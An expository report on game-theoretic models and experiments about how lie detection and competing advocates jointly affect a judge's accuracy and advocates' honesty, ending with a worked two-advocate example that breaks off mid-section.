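# Competing advocates when each side's lies are detected only some of the time

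## One advocate and a detector that misses some lies

Many institutions settle questions by letting interested parties argue in front of someone who has to decide. Lawyers argue before a court, candidates before voters, and sellers before buyers. The person deciding usually knows less than the people arguing, but has two common protections against deception. One is rivalry, where a second party with opposite aims has a reason to contest the first one's claims. The other is detection, such as a fact-checker, a pre-sale inspection, or a search of the records, which exposes some false statements and misses others. Economists know a good deal about each protection on its own, but much less about how the two combine. A fact-checker may add little when there is already a rival, or the two may strengthen each other, and checking only one side may change the honesty of both.

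An advocate (economists say "sender") is an informed party who wants a particular ruling whatever the truth is. The judge (the "receiver") is the uninformed party who hears the advocates and decides, and could also be a voter or a buyer. A lie is a statement whose literal content is false; hiding true evidence counts as concealment rather than lying. The detection rate, q, is the probability that the detector flags a given lie to the judge.

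Most of the theory of detectable lying has a single advocate. Even in that setting, honesty (how rarely the advocate lies) differs from accuracy (how often the judge rules correctly). In several of the models below, a better detector improves only one of them, or neither.

### More detection, more lies

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyze the simplest case. Their model is abstract, but it can be pictured as an advocate who wants a judge to approve a project that is either good or bad. The judge wants to approve good projects and reject bad ones, initially puts the chance that the project is good at one third, and approves only if that chance reaches one half. The default ruling, which the judge would make on prior belief alone, is therefore to reject. The advocate knows the truth and calls the project "good" or "bad". The detector flags a false statement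 with probability q and never flags a true one.

The advocate also has what economists call commitment. Before learning anything about the project, the advocate announces a reporting rule and then has to follow it. The rule may include lying, such as calling every good project good and half of the bad ones good too. Nobody states such a rule outright, but a firm that publishes a lenient test in advance and must then report the result is in much the same position.

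In an example with 900 projects, 300 are good and 600 are bad. Min and Ederer's formulas give the advocate's best rule at each detection rate, and the counts follow from that rule.

| Detection rate q | Bad projects called good (of 600) | Of these, flagged | Good projects called bad (of 300) | Correct rulings (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
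| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 560 | 420 | 160 | 720 |

Without a detector, the judge hears "good" 600 times, and the claim is true in 300 of them. Even odds are just enough for approval, so the judge approves all 600 and gets 300 wrong. The judge makes as many correct rulings as someone who rejected everything without listening.

If a detector catches a quarter of all lies and the advocate has not yet adjusted to it, it flags 75 of the 300 lies and misses 225. The judge then sees 525 unflagged claims of "good", of which 300 are true, so an unflagged claim is true 57% of the time. The absence of a flag makes a claim slightly more likely to be true because a lie might have been flagged. The judge would be right on 675 projects, which is an improvement.

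But at 57% the judge is more confident than approval requires, so the advocate can lie more and still win approval. With 400 lies, the detector flags 100, 300 get through, and the odds are even again. The same adjustment works for any q up to one half, with the advocate lying about a bad project with probability 0.5/(1 − q). That probability is one half at q = 0, two thirds at q = 0.25 and one at q = 0.5. The number of undetected lies stays the same, so the extra lies cancel the detector's benefit and the judge's accuracy stays at two thirds.

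At q = 0.5 the advocate is lying about every bad project, so beyond that point a better detector helps the judge. For a prior belief μ and an approval threshold t, this turning point is q = 1 − μ(1 − t)/(t(1 − μ)), which rises as the judge gets harder to persuade. If only one project in ten were good and the threshold were still one half, the turning point would be about 0.89, so a detector that caught 85% of lies would not help the judge.

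In the last row of the table, where q = 0.75, the advocate calls 160 good projects bad, falsely conceding that the other side is right. The advocate makes these false concessions partly in the hope that the detector will catch them. When the detector flags "bad" as a lie, the judge knows the project is good and approves it, which happens 120 times. The other 40 false concessions go unflagged and mix with 40 truthful ones. Each of these 80 projects is equally likely to be good or bad, and the judge approves them all. The advocate wins 480 approvals in total, compared with 450 from calling every project good. The advocate now lies about 720 of the 900 projects, up from 300 with no detector, yet the judge rules correctly on 720 instead of 600. It is doubtful that anyone argues like this outside a model, since the strategy needs a judge who knows the reporting rule exactly and reasons from it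 without error.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, an advocate caught lying loses the ruling and nothing else. A further penalty c, such as a fine or a ruined reputation, would push the other way, as Min and Ederer acknowledge. Such penalties probably matter a great deal outside theory. Min and Ederer open with Donald Trump's first presidency, when his rate of false claims rose while fact-checkers paid more attention. But one politician's record cannot separate the effect of fact-checking from everything else that changed in those years, and a 2015 study by Nyhan and Reifler indicated that fact-checking may discourage politicians from making false claims. The model does not describe politicians who expect a lie to hurt them at the next election.

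The detector's value also depends on what the advocate is allowed to say. Suppose the advocate may also say "the project is either good or bad", which is always true. The advocate says it of every good project and half the bad ones, and admits that the remaining bad ones are bad. The advocate never lies, so the detector has nothing to flag even at q = 1, and the judge is right two thirds of the time, exactly as with no detector. When the truth can take three or more values, the judge learns from a flag that the statement was false but not which of the other values is true. Min and Ederer prove that detection then does not change either party's payoff, however high q is.

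If false alarms, where the detector flags a true statement, are rare and q is low, the judge's payoff still does not change, but the advocate wins less often. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 5% would cut approvals from 66.7% of projects to 63.3%. The losses come from honest claims about good projects that the detector wrongly flags.

Everyone in the model also knows q. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) covers advocates who are unsure how often someone will check them. Min and Ederer's case is the version with two possible truths and one known rate. The 2026 paper also shows that an observer cannot tell from an advocate's preferences among reporting rules alone whether the advocate is worried about fact-checking.

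### Without a promise

The most important assumption is commitment, meaning that the advocate is bound by an earlier promise about what to say. Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk. Statements carry no direct penalty, and the advocate says whatever works best after learning the truth. With no detector, cheap talk is useless to a judge whose interests the advocate does not share, because advocates with bad projects would copy whatever advocates with good ones said. The judge therefore keeps to the default ruling.

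Levkun (2022), in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, adds a fact-checker to this game. The checker decides in advance how often to check each claim, and a check sometimes fails to reach a verdict. A successful check confirms a true claim or exposes a false one, whereas Min and Ederer's detector only exposes lies. If the prior is still one third and the threshold one half, the judge approves only when a check has confirmed the claim. An advocate with a bad project therefore never wins, and one with a good project wins whenever the check succeeds. Any successful checking improves the judge's accuracy, which rises from 67% with no checks to 75% if a quarter of claims are successfully checked and 83% if half are. Under commitment, a detector that caught a quarter or a half of all lies did not help the judge.

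However, a more accurate detector does not make advocates more honest. Only a check that never fails can deter those with bad projects from lying. At any lower checking rate, they still claim "good" at least half the time. If they lied less than that, unchecked claims would be true often enough to earn approval, and they would gain by lying again. In this equilibrium, they do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth.

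Levkun models a checker who has motives and costs of their own. When the default ruling is rejection, checks can only help the advocate, because they can show that a good project is good. A checker who simply wants approvals will therefore accept a higher cost per check than one who shares the judge's aims (twice as high, at a threshold of one half). When the cost falls between the most each would accept, the judge is better off with the biased checker, because the loyal one won't check. Adding a second checker can also backfire, since each may leave the work to the other.

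Lying does fall as detection improves in the cheap-talk model of Dziuda and Salas, *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), where the advocate's quality can take many values rather than two. As Levkun summarises it, advocates with weak cases lie, some of those with strong cases tell the truth, and a higher detection rate always gives the judge more information. Min and Ederer describe this result as the opposite of their own and attribute the difference to commitment. They also point out as a weakness that cheap-talk games tend to have many equilibria (stable patterns of talk and belief), and that Dziuda and Salas need two extra assumptions about what the judge would think after unexpected statements to narrow these down to one.

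An advocate and a judge who want partly the same thing can do better still. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov 2019) shows that complete truthfulness is then possible even when the detector catches fewer than half of all lies. But the judge's best outcome does not rise steadily with the detection rate. When the advocate must make precise claims, complete truthfulness is possible only at perfect detection and within a band of intermediate rates, so improving the detector can make it impossible. When the advocate can make vague claims, complete truthfulness is possible at every sufficiently high rate, the reverse of vagueness's effect under commitment. In Min and Ederer's model, where the advocate wants the same ruling regardless of the facts and so shares no interest with the judge, complete truthfulness never occurs.

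Most real advocates fall somewhere between a binding promise and none. Min and Ederer model this with a promise that holds only some of the time, without the judge knowing when. Suppose it holds one time in three. At low detection rates, a promise this weak cannot make an unflagged "good" believable. The advocate's best hope of getting a good project approved is to call it bad and have the lie flagged, and the judge approves only then. Accuracy rises with the detection rate q, from 67% towards 75% as q nears 0.25. At that point an unflagged "good" becomes as likely to be true as false. The advocate switches to claiming "good", the judge starts to approve unflagged "good" claims, and accuracy drops back to 67%. It stays there until q = 0.5 and does not regain 75% until q = 0.625, so a judge whose detector improved from 24% to 60% would rule less accurately.

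By Min and Ederer's formulas, the drop remains even when there is no promise at all. It moves to q = 0.5 and becomes larger, from about 83% to 67%. The work of Dziuda and Salas suggests instead that the drop disappears without a promise. For this case Min and Ederer choose, out of several equilibria, the one the advocate likes best, so the choice of equilibrium, as well as commitment, probably explains why the two papers disagree.

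Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that people exploit commitment as fully as these models require. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put cheap talk, commitment and verifiable statements into one framework. In theory, as senders' power to commit grows, the judge should learn less if messages are verifiable and more if they are not. With full commitment, verifiability should make no difference. Subjects moved in the predicted directions, but some senders seemed not to recognize their commitment power, revealing too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they were not. Such senders would be unlikely to increase their lying by exactly the amount that cancels a detector's effect.

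### Substitutes and complements

With a second advocate, we need a precise way to describe how detection and rivalry combine. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) defines two sources of information as complements if, in every decision problem, each is more valuable when the other is available, and as substitutes if each is less valuable. This definition is too strict for advocates, and it doesn't account for how they change what they say once a detector is introduced. A looser definition considers one judge making one decision and includes those changes.

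Detection and rivalry are substitutes for accuracy if a detector raises the judge's share of correct rulings by less when there is a rival than when there is only one advocate. They are complements if it raises that share by more. In Min and Ederer's commitment model, a detector with q = 0.25 does not raise the share against a lone advocate, so any gain with a rival present would make the two complements. In Levkun's cheap-talk model with one advocate, successfully checking a quarter of claims raises the share by 8 percentage points. If a rival alone already brought the judge to 95%, a detector could add at most 5 points, and the two would be substitutes only because so little room was left for improvement.

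Detection and rivalry can be complements for accurate rulings and substitutes for honesty, or the reverse, so honesty needs its own comparison, using the advocate's rate of truth-telling instead of the judge's rate of correct rulings. The gains in honesty can be negative. In Min and Ederer's example, a detector with q = 0.25 raises lying about bad projects from 50% to 67%. If the same detector left lying unchanged when a rival was present, detection and rivalry would count as complements for honesty, even though detection had made nobody more honest.

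Economists also speak of strategic substitutes and strategic complements, which describe how one advocate's behaviour responds to the other's. Lying is a strategic complement if more lying by one side makes it worthwhile for the other to lie more, and a strategic substitute if it makes the other's best reply more truthful. The distinction matters most for a one-sided detector, which checks only one advocate or checks one far more than the other. If the detector makes the checked advocate more careful, the unchecked rival also becomes more careful when lying is a strategic complement, but lies more when it is a strategic substitute. Either response could occur whether detection and rivalry are substitutes or complements for the judge.

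## Two opposed advocates with no detector

In the example of the 900 projects, suppose the advocate who always wants approval (the supporter) now faces a second advocate who always wants rejection (the opponent). The judge still has no detector and may rule correctly on all 900 projects or on only 600, depending mostly on what the advocates can fake.

If both advocates know the truth and face no penalty for what they say, the judge gets 600 right, the same as under the default ruling. To see why, suppose the judge approved good projects more often than bad ones. Now consider a project for which the supporter says what it would say about a good project, and the opponent says what it would say about a bad one. The judge hears this pair of statements both when the supporter lies about a bad project and when the opponent lies about a good one. If the pair wins approval more often than bad projects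 usually do, the supporter gains by lying. If it doesn't, it wins approval less often than good projects usually do, and the opponent gains by lying. One of them always has a reason to lie, so the judge can't approve good projects more often than bad ones in equilibrium.

### Tests that nobody can fake

The strongest results in favour of rivalry come from models in which advocates commission tests instead of making statements. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), advocates initially know only what the judge knows. Each can choose any test at no cost, and the judge sees all the results. An advocate may choose a lenient test but cannot alter its result.

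Acting alone, the supporter would again win 600 approvals, half of them for bad projects. An opponent can undo almost all of this with a further test on the 600 that proves 10 of the good projects good. The other 590 then contain 290 good projects and 300 bad ones, so the judge approves the 10 and rejects the rest. But the supporter could have chosen a test that also proved 10 of the bad projects bad. The remaining 580 would then be back at even odds, and the judge would approve them.

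The advocates in the model choose their tests simultaneously, so this exchange never takes place, but it shows why no pile can contain both good and bad projects in equilibrium. The advocate who loses a mixed pile could pull a few projects out, concede them and win the rest. Both advocates are content with their tests only when every pile is entirely good or entirely bad, and then the judge rules correctly on all 900 projects.

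Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version. If one advocate's gain is always the other's loss, and the ruling depends enough on what the judge believes, full revelation is the only outcome when advocates do not randomize. Each advocate can add to what the judge knows but cannot take anything away. Full revelation is therefore an equilibrium with any two advocates, because once one reveals everything, the other's choice makes no difference. This is true even if both share the same interest and would rather reveal nothing, a prediction Gentzkow and Kamenica find unappealing. Opposed interests matter because they eliminate all the other equilibria.

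The opponent's test in the example sorted exactly the projects that had passed the supporter's test. Two laboratories working separately could not do that. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) therefore assumes that the two tests' results are independent given the truth about a project. An advocate can then no longer single out particular projects from a group that the other side's test has put together, but can still design a test with results strong enough to outweigh whatever the other side finds.

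Suppose the opponent's test gives a bad mark to nine in ten bad projects and one in ten good ones. The supporter can reply with a test that clears all 300 good projects and 30 of the 600 bad ones. On average, the opponent's test gives a bad mark to 57 of the cleared projects, 30 good and 27 bad. Even these are more likely good than bad, so the judge approves all 330. If the opponent had revealed everything, the judge would have approved only 300. The supporter can exploit any test that leaves some doubt in the same way, by clearing few enough bad projects, and the opponent can similarly exploit the supporter's test. With two possible truths, Ravindran and Cui show that every equilibrium reveals the truth unless the advocates are indifferent to everything the judge might learn.

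The proof relies on each advocate being able to reveal everything. Each can therefore get at least the payoff that full revelation would give, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more. The result also holds, except in rare borderline cases, if the advocates start with private but inconclusive information, as a defence lawyer might have about a client's guilt. It usually holds too if each can choose only how many people to test, provided the sample can be as large as they like and full revelation remains available.

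Competition can fail to inform the judge when the advocates have only a few tests to choose from. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, the judge starts at even odds, and either advocate alone would choose a test that moves the judge to roughly 25% or 75%. Each can also choose a nearly worthless test, which moves the judge by about one percentage point. The advocates' payoffs depend on the judge reaching slightly different beliefs, and one advocate's nearly worthless test is enough to make the other miss the belief they need. In the only equilibrium, both choose that test, and the judge's belief stays between 47% and 53%. The payoffs are contrived, but the example proves that competition between perfectly opposed advocates can leave a judge less informed than either advocate alone would.

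Gentzkow and Kamenica assume, among other things, that the judge absorbs all the evidence without effort, so nobody can bury the other side's findings under useless ones. That seems doubtful for a jury, and more so for an electorate. Their most important assumption here, though, is that the results are genuine. They note that their conclusions still hold if advocates see their results privately and disclose only some of them, as long as the judge knows which tests they ran and whatever they disclose is true. Rivals who can hide evidence but not lie are a separate case. Once advocates can lie, the argument above fails, because an advocate's claim to have revealed everything may itself be false.

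### Lies that cost more the bigger they are

Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, analyzes the case where advocates can lie but are penalized for it. A project's quality is a number, and the judge wants to approve the project if that number is zero or more. Both advocates know the number, and each privately reports a number to the judge. A truthful report carries no penalty, and the penalty for a misreport grows with its distance from the truth. In Vaccari's main example, a favorable ruling is worth 1 to each advocate and the penalty equals the distance from the truth, so neither advocate misreports by more than 1.

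Some lying happens in every equilibrium of this model. If the judge believed everything, the supporter could pass off a project of quality −0.01 as +0.01 at almost no cost. The judge also never ignores the advocates, because an ignored advocate would save money by telling the truth, and the judge should then listen.

The judge still always rules correctly in some equilibria. In one of them, the supporter reports 1 for every project with a value between 0 and 1 and tells the truth about better ones. The opponent always tells the truth, and the judge approves only if the supporter reports at least 1. To get a bad project approved, the supporter would have to exaggerate by more than 1 and would lose more from the lie than it would gain from approval, so a report of at least 1 proves that the project is good.

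This equilibrium depends on the judge holding a strange belief. Suppose the quality is 0.25 and the supporter avoids the cost of exaggerating by reporting 0.25. The opponent, who always reports truthfully in this equilibrium, also reports 0.25. Both advocates have told the judge that the project is good, including the one who wants it rejected. The judge must reject it anyway, because otherwise the supporter would never exaggerate. To justify the rejection, the judge has to think that the project is probably bad and that the opponent bore the cost of lying to argue against their own interest.

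Vaccari applies two standard checks. The first requires a judge who hears something unexpected to blame a single advocate whenever a single departure could explain it. The second requires the equilibrium to survive a tiny chance that the judge mishears a report. No equilibrium in which the judge always rules correctly passes either check, unless advocates can stay silent without penalty. In that case, one advocate may say nothing while the judge relies entirely on the other. Even a tiny penalty for silence removes this exception.

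Essentially only one equilibrium, which Vaccari calls adversarial, satisfies two mild conditions on the judge's beliefs. In the symmetric example, the judge in effect averages the two reports and approves if the average is at least zero. When the quality is above 0.5 or below −0.5, a lie big enough to change the ruling isn't worth telling for the advocate in the wrong, so both advocates tell the truth.

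In closer cases, the advocates randomize. At a quality of 0.25, each tells the truth half the time. When the supporter lies, the report falls between 0.25 and 0.75, and when the opponent lies, it falls between −0.75 and −0.25. The supporter sometimes lies despite being in the right, because an honest report would lose to a lying opponent. If the opponent tells the truth, both reports are positive and the judge learns the exact quality, since neither advocate would lie against their own interest. If the opponent lies, the judge usually rejects the project, so the ruling is wrong three times in eight overall. By Vaccari's formulas, the chance of a wrong ruling is (1 − 4θ²)/2 for a quality θ between −0.5 and 0.5, which rises to one half as the quality approaches zero.

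The same setting with a lone supporter also has many equilibria. In the one the supporter prefers, which Vaccari's related work identifies as the most robust, the supporter reports 0.5 for every project between −0.5 and 0.5, and the judge approves them all. Suppose there are 900 new projects, equally likely to be good or bad, with 300 spread evenly over this range. The lone supporter lies about all 300, and the judge gets 150 wrong. With an opponent present, the judge gets 100 wrong, and each advocate lies about 150 projects on average. Adding the opponent halves the supporter's lying and cuts the judge's errors by a third, but the total number of lies stays the same because the opponent tells half of them.

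### Reading the cost as a punishment

Vaccari suggests that the cost of misreporting might represent expected damage to a reputation. In the terms used for a single advocate, this cost would be the detection rate times the penalty c. For example, a cost of half the value of the ruling could reflect a 10% chance of exposure and a penalty of five times the value of the ruling.

Better detection or a heavier punishment raises the expected penalty for lying. If that penalty doubles in Vaccari's example, the close range shrinks by half, to between −0.25 and 0.25, and contains 150 of the 900 projects instead of 300. The judge then makes 75 errors instead of 150 with a lone supporter, and 50 instead of 100 with two advocates. Punishment and rivalry are therefore substitutes, since the higher penalty prevents fewer errors when the supporter has a rival. This comparison assumes that the lone supporter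 gets their favourite equilibrium.

Two other results bear on whom to punish and for which lies. Vaccari finds that raising the penalty for lying for one advocate leads both to reveal more. If the penalty rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie, an advocate who lies is more likely to tell a big lie than a small one. This is because each advocate has to lie in a pattern that leaves the rival indifferent between a smaller lie and a bigger one. When the last bit of exaggeration adds a lot to the rival's penalty, it must also add more to the rival's chance of winning, which happens only if the other advocate often tells big lies.

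The reading works best for punishment that comes after the ruling, such as a perjury charge or a lost reputation, and does not fit a detector that informs the judge. In Vaccari's model the judge never sees a flag, so the cost of lying can deter lies but does not help the judge spot them. When the reports conflict over a project of quality 0.25, the judge in the model has to guess, and a flag on the opponent's report would help, so the calculation above may well understate what a detector adds when a rival is present.

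The cost of lying in Vaccari's model also doesn't depend on who wins. A real advocate whose lie comes out before the ruling would probably lose the ruling too, which hurts most when the lie would otherwise have worked. Small lies carry almost no cost in the model, whereas a detector that catches every lie with the same probability, as in Min and Ederer's model, would make a small exaggeration as risky as a large one. If the only possible claims are "good" and "bad", all lies are the same size, so they can't escalate gradually as they do in Vaccari's model. His model also leaves out false alarms, since telling the truth never carries a cost.

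### In the laboratory

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested a version of this game on 192 students at the University of Trento. In each of 30 rounds the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it to two senders. A judge guessed whether it was positive or negative, earning 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. One sender earned 800 extra points if the judge guessed "positive", and the other if the judge guessed "negative". Senders lost about 8.3 points for every unit of misreporting, so a lie of more than 96 units would always lose more than it gained. In some sessions both senders reported, and in others only the one who wanted "positive" did. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

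Judges guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two, and their earnings did not differ significantly. Senders told the exact truth in 56.5% of reports when alone and 49.2% when they had a rival. Adding a second sender roughly doubled total spending on misreporting, from 86 points per group to 182, and reduced total earnings.

In theory, the judge could have been right every time in either treatment. In the equilibria where some lies succeed, the judge would be right about 53% of the time with one sender and 62% with two. Actual judges did better than that in both treatments, but adding a rival improved their accuracy by much less than predicted. Much of the gap comes from the lone senders, who claimed that a negative number was positive only 39% of the time, instead of the predicted 95%. Because they lied so much less, the judge had less to gain from a rival. Competing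 senders also lied less than predicted, making false claims about the sign 41% to 46% of the time instead of 60%.

The average combines two very different results. Judges were right 95% of the time when the two reports agreed on the sign, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when they disagreed. By these figures, the reports disagreed in nearly half the rounds. A detector would help most in those rounds, since even an occasional flag could show which report to discount.

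Albertazzi and colleagues write that adding a second sender left judges better informed in some earlier experiments but not in others. Their own experiment only partly supports the punishment interpretation, because senders paid a guaranteed fee for each lie and could see the fee on the screen before reporting. People may respond differently to a small chance of a large penalty.

Two speakers can also share an interest in misleading the judge. In *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, Bayindir and colleagues (2020) had 92 students in Ankara play a game in which each speaker earned 4.5 Turkish lira if the judge chose wrongly and 0.5 if the judge chose correctly. The judge earned 1 lira for a wrong choice and 9 for a correct one. Lying carried no penalty. Theory predicts that messages will be true half the time, and earlier experiments with one speaker had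 found significantly more honesty. When two speakers reported at once, 54% of messages were true, which was not significantly different from 50%. With only 23 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small real effect.

When the two speakers reported at the same time and their messages matched, the messages were true 58% of the time, and judges acted on them 56.5% of the time. In the Trento experiment, agreement between opposed senders led judges to the right answer 95% of the time. The games differ in other ways, most obviously because lying cost money in Trento, but some of the gap probably arises because the Trento senders were opposed. Allies can agree by telling the same lie, but opponents can agree on the sign only if one of them concedes.

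## A small game with two advocates and a detector on each

If two opposed advocates contradict each other about whether a project is good or bad, exactly one of them is lying. The Trento judges did no better than chance in that situation, but they had no detector. The game below gives the judge a detector for each advocate. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published model, and is small enough to solve by hand. It can show how rivalry and detection interact among people who reason perfectly, which differs somewhat from how they interact in a courtroom or an election.

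### The rules

Advocate A always wants approval and advocate B always wants rejection. Both know whether the project is good. The judge knows only that the probability that it is good, m, is one third, so among 900 projects A is right in 300 cases and B in 600. The judge wants to make as many correct rulings as possible, and the default ruling is for B.

The advocate who is right says so. The advocate who is wrong either lies by claiming to be right or concedes. The detector flags A's lies with probability qA and B's lies with probability qB, and for now it never flags a true statement. Winning the ruling is worth 1. An advocate caught lying loses the ruling and also incurs a penalty c of 1/2. Nobody can make a binding promise beforehand, and everybody knows all of these numbers.

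The judge can then tell which advocate is right in most projects. If an advocate concedes or the detector flags them, the other advocate is right. The judge is unsure only when the advocates disagree and the detector flags neither. In that case the judge rules for A with some probability r, and everything else in the game depends on r.

The game requires an advocate who is right to say so. Without this rule, an advocate might concede falsely in the hope of getting caught, since the flag would prove them right, as happens in some of Min and Ederer's cases. If there were no penalty for a caught lie and both detection rates were 0.1, A would win 10% of the good projects by telling the truth and 19% by conceding falsely. With the penalty of 1/2, telling the truth is worth slightly more to A (0.15 against 0.14), and it remains the better choice in every case tabulated below. The rule therefore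 doesn't change any of the results at this penalty, and it simplifies the algebra by excluding an unlikely tactic.

### When a lie pays

An advocate who is wrong and concedes gets nothing and pays nothing. If A lies instead, the detector catches the lie with probability qA and A pays c. With probability 1 − qA the lie gets through, and the judge then rules for A with probability r. So A gains from lying only if

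(1 − qA) · r ≥ c · qA, which is the same as r ≥ tA, where tA = c · qA/(1 − qA).

tA is the lowest chance of winning an unflagged disagreement at which a lie is worth the risk for A. With a penalty of 1/2, tA is about 0.06 when the detector catches 10% of A's lies, 0.33 when it catches 40%, and 0.5 when it catches 50%. B wins an unflagged disagreement with probability 1 − r, so B lies only if 1 − r is at least tB. The formula for tB is the same as for tA, with qB in place of qA.

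The judge can use only one number, r, to discourage both advocates from lying. Lowering r makes lying less attractive to A and more attractive to B. Both stay honest only if r is at most tA and 1 − r is at most tB. If tA + tB is less than 1, no value of r meets both conditions, so at least one advocate lies.

### Who lies, and how often

If the detector catches a tenth of each side's lies, tA + tB is only about 0.11. Suppose both advocates lied whenever they were wrong. B would then lie on 300 projects and go undetected on 270, while A would lie on 600 and go undetected on 540. An unflagged disagreement would be twice as likely to involve a lie by A as a lie by B. The judge would therefore side with B in every such disagreement, and A would incur penalties for lies that never won anything.

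If A never lied, every unflagged disagreement would mean that B was lying, so the judge would always side with A. That would give A a strong reason to start lying.

The game settles between the two. B lies about all 300 good projects and A lies about half of the 600 bad ones, so each tells 300 lies, of which 270 go undetected. The judge faces 540 unflagged disagreements in which each side is equally likely to be right, and rules for A in one of every 18. That rate equals tA, so A does equally well by lying and by conceding. B wins the other 17 and has no reason to concede.

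However the judge splits the 540, half of those rulings are wrong, so the judge gets 270 of the 900 projects wrong and 630 right.

The general solution has the same form. Let eB = m(1 − qB) be the share of all projects on which B would tell an undetected lie if B lied whenever it was wrong, and let eA = (1 − m)(1 − qA) be the same share for A. Whenever tA + tB is below 1, the advocate with the smaller e always lies when wrong. The other, when wrong, lies with probability equal to the smaller e divided by the larger, which makes the two kinds of undetected lie equally common. The judge then errs on a share of projects equal to the smaller e.

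| qA | qB | How often A lies when wrong | Correct rulings | Rulings for A (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 70% | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 70% | 210 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 80% | 140 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 80% | 240 |

B lies at every opportunity in all four rows. The judge already leans towards B, so B's undetected lies about good projects are the rarer kind, and B can keep telling them.

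The penalty does not affect how often A lies. If c rose from 1/2 to 1 in the second row, A would still lie about 75% of bad projects. The judge would rule for A in two out of three unflagged disagreements instead of one in three, because A would need better odds to be willing to lie. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen 1993) has a similar result for a single lobbyist who may bluff and a politician who may pay to check. The lobbyist's bluffing rate depends on how much checking costs and how much the decision matters to the politician, not on how much the lobbyist stands to gain. In both games the liar has to lie at the rate that keeps the other party undecided, so the rate depends on what is at stake for the other party.

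This is also the least believable part of the solution. An undecided judge has no particular reason to rule for A one time in 18 rather than one time in five. Only the first rate keeps everyone's behaviour stable, but the equilibrium doesn't explain how a judge would find it.

### Checking only one side

Between the first two rows of the table, the detector gets better at catching A and stays the same for B. A responds by lying about 450 bad projects instead of 300. The detector catches 180 of these lies, but 270 still get through, and the judge is right exactly as often as before. The total number of lies caught on both sides rises from 60 to 210, so the advocates' total penalties are three and a half times as large.

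A is still better off. When A's lies are easier to catch, the judge has to side with A more often in unflagged disagreements (one in three instead of one in 18) to keep A willing to lie. A wins 120 of the 300 good projects instead of 45, and breaks even on the bad ones as before. An advocate whom the judge distrusts from the start would therefore have reason to volunteer for scrutiny, but B, the favoured advocate, would not, because closer checking only makes B lose more rulings and incur more penalties.

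If the detector gets better at catching B instead, the judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. B still lies about all 300 good projects, but only 180 of the lies now get through. The detector on A is unchanged, yet A cuts back from 300 lies to 200. A's lies succeed when the judge mistakes them for honest claims that B has falsely contradicted. When fewer of B's lies get through, an unflagged disagreement is more likely to mean that A is lying, so A has to lie less to keep the judge in doubt. Lying is thus a strategic complement for A in this game, although B lies as often as before and only the share of those lies that get through has fallen.

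If only one advocate can be checked, it should probably be the one the judge is already inclined to believe. Without any information, the judge's only mistakes are rejecting good projects, and only a flag on B can reveal those for certain. This advice depends on the judge's lean. If good and bad projects were equally common, a detector that caught 10% of the lies on each side would leave the judge right 55% of the time. Catching 40% on either side alone would raise that to 70%, and catching 40% on the other side too would add nothing. With only one side raised, the better-checked advocate would still lie at every opportunity, and the less-checked one would concede a third of the time.

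A detector on A can improve the judge's accuracy if it is strong enough. With qB at 0.1, accuracy begins to rise once the detector catches more than 55% of A's lies. Above that point, A's undetected lies are rarer than B's, so A lies at every opportunity and B begins to concede.

### What the second advocate adds

The judge's accuracy with A alone is the baseline for telling whether detection and rivalry are substitutes or complements. When the detector improves, a lone A lies more and cancels the gain, as in Min and Ederer's model. A lies about 333 of the 600 bad projects when the detection rate is 0.1 and about 500 when it is 0.4, and the judge is right 67% of the time in both cases. The next table applies one detection rate to every advocate who speaks.

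| Detection rate | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the row without detection, the rival is worth nothing, which is the cheap-talk result from the previous section. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) contains a proof of this for competitive debate between AI systems. When messages are free and the debaters' aims are opposed, a judge who hears the debate makes as many errors on average as one who doesn't.

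Raising the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.4 does not improve the judge's accuracy when A is the only advocate, but it adds ten percentage points when A has a rival, so detection and rivalry are complements for accuracy. When A is alone and tells the truth, the detector stays silent, and the judge cannot tell that silence from a missed lie. When B contradicts A, one of them is lying, and catching the lie establishes the truth about the project whichever side told it. With a rival present, a detector that can only expose lies therefore works something like the fact-checker in Levkun's model, who can also confirm a true claim. A judge who hears both advocates is right 75% of the time when a quarter of lies are caught, the same accuracy as Levkun's judge when a quarter of claims are successfully checked.

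The results for B alone weaken this as a case for rivalry. Up to a detection rate of one half, a judge who hears only B, and believes B unless a flag appears, does exactly as well as one who hears both. The improvement over A alone comes from adding an advocate whose lies are worth catching, and A contributes nothing in the range where both advocates still lie.

A lone A lies about a bad project 56% of the time when the detection rate is 0.1 and 83% of the time when it is 0.4. With a rival, A lies about a bad project half the time at both rates. Detection and rivalry are therefore complements for honesty too, but only because the rival keeps higher detection from making A lie more.

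### When both sides are honest

The last two rows of the table depend on the penalty. With only one advocate, an honest advocate would earn complete trust, so any undetected lie would certainly win. The advocate stays honest only if the expected penalty for lying, c · q, is at least the expected gain, 1 − q, which means q ≥ 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1/2, the detector has to catch at least two thirds of lies.

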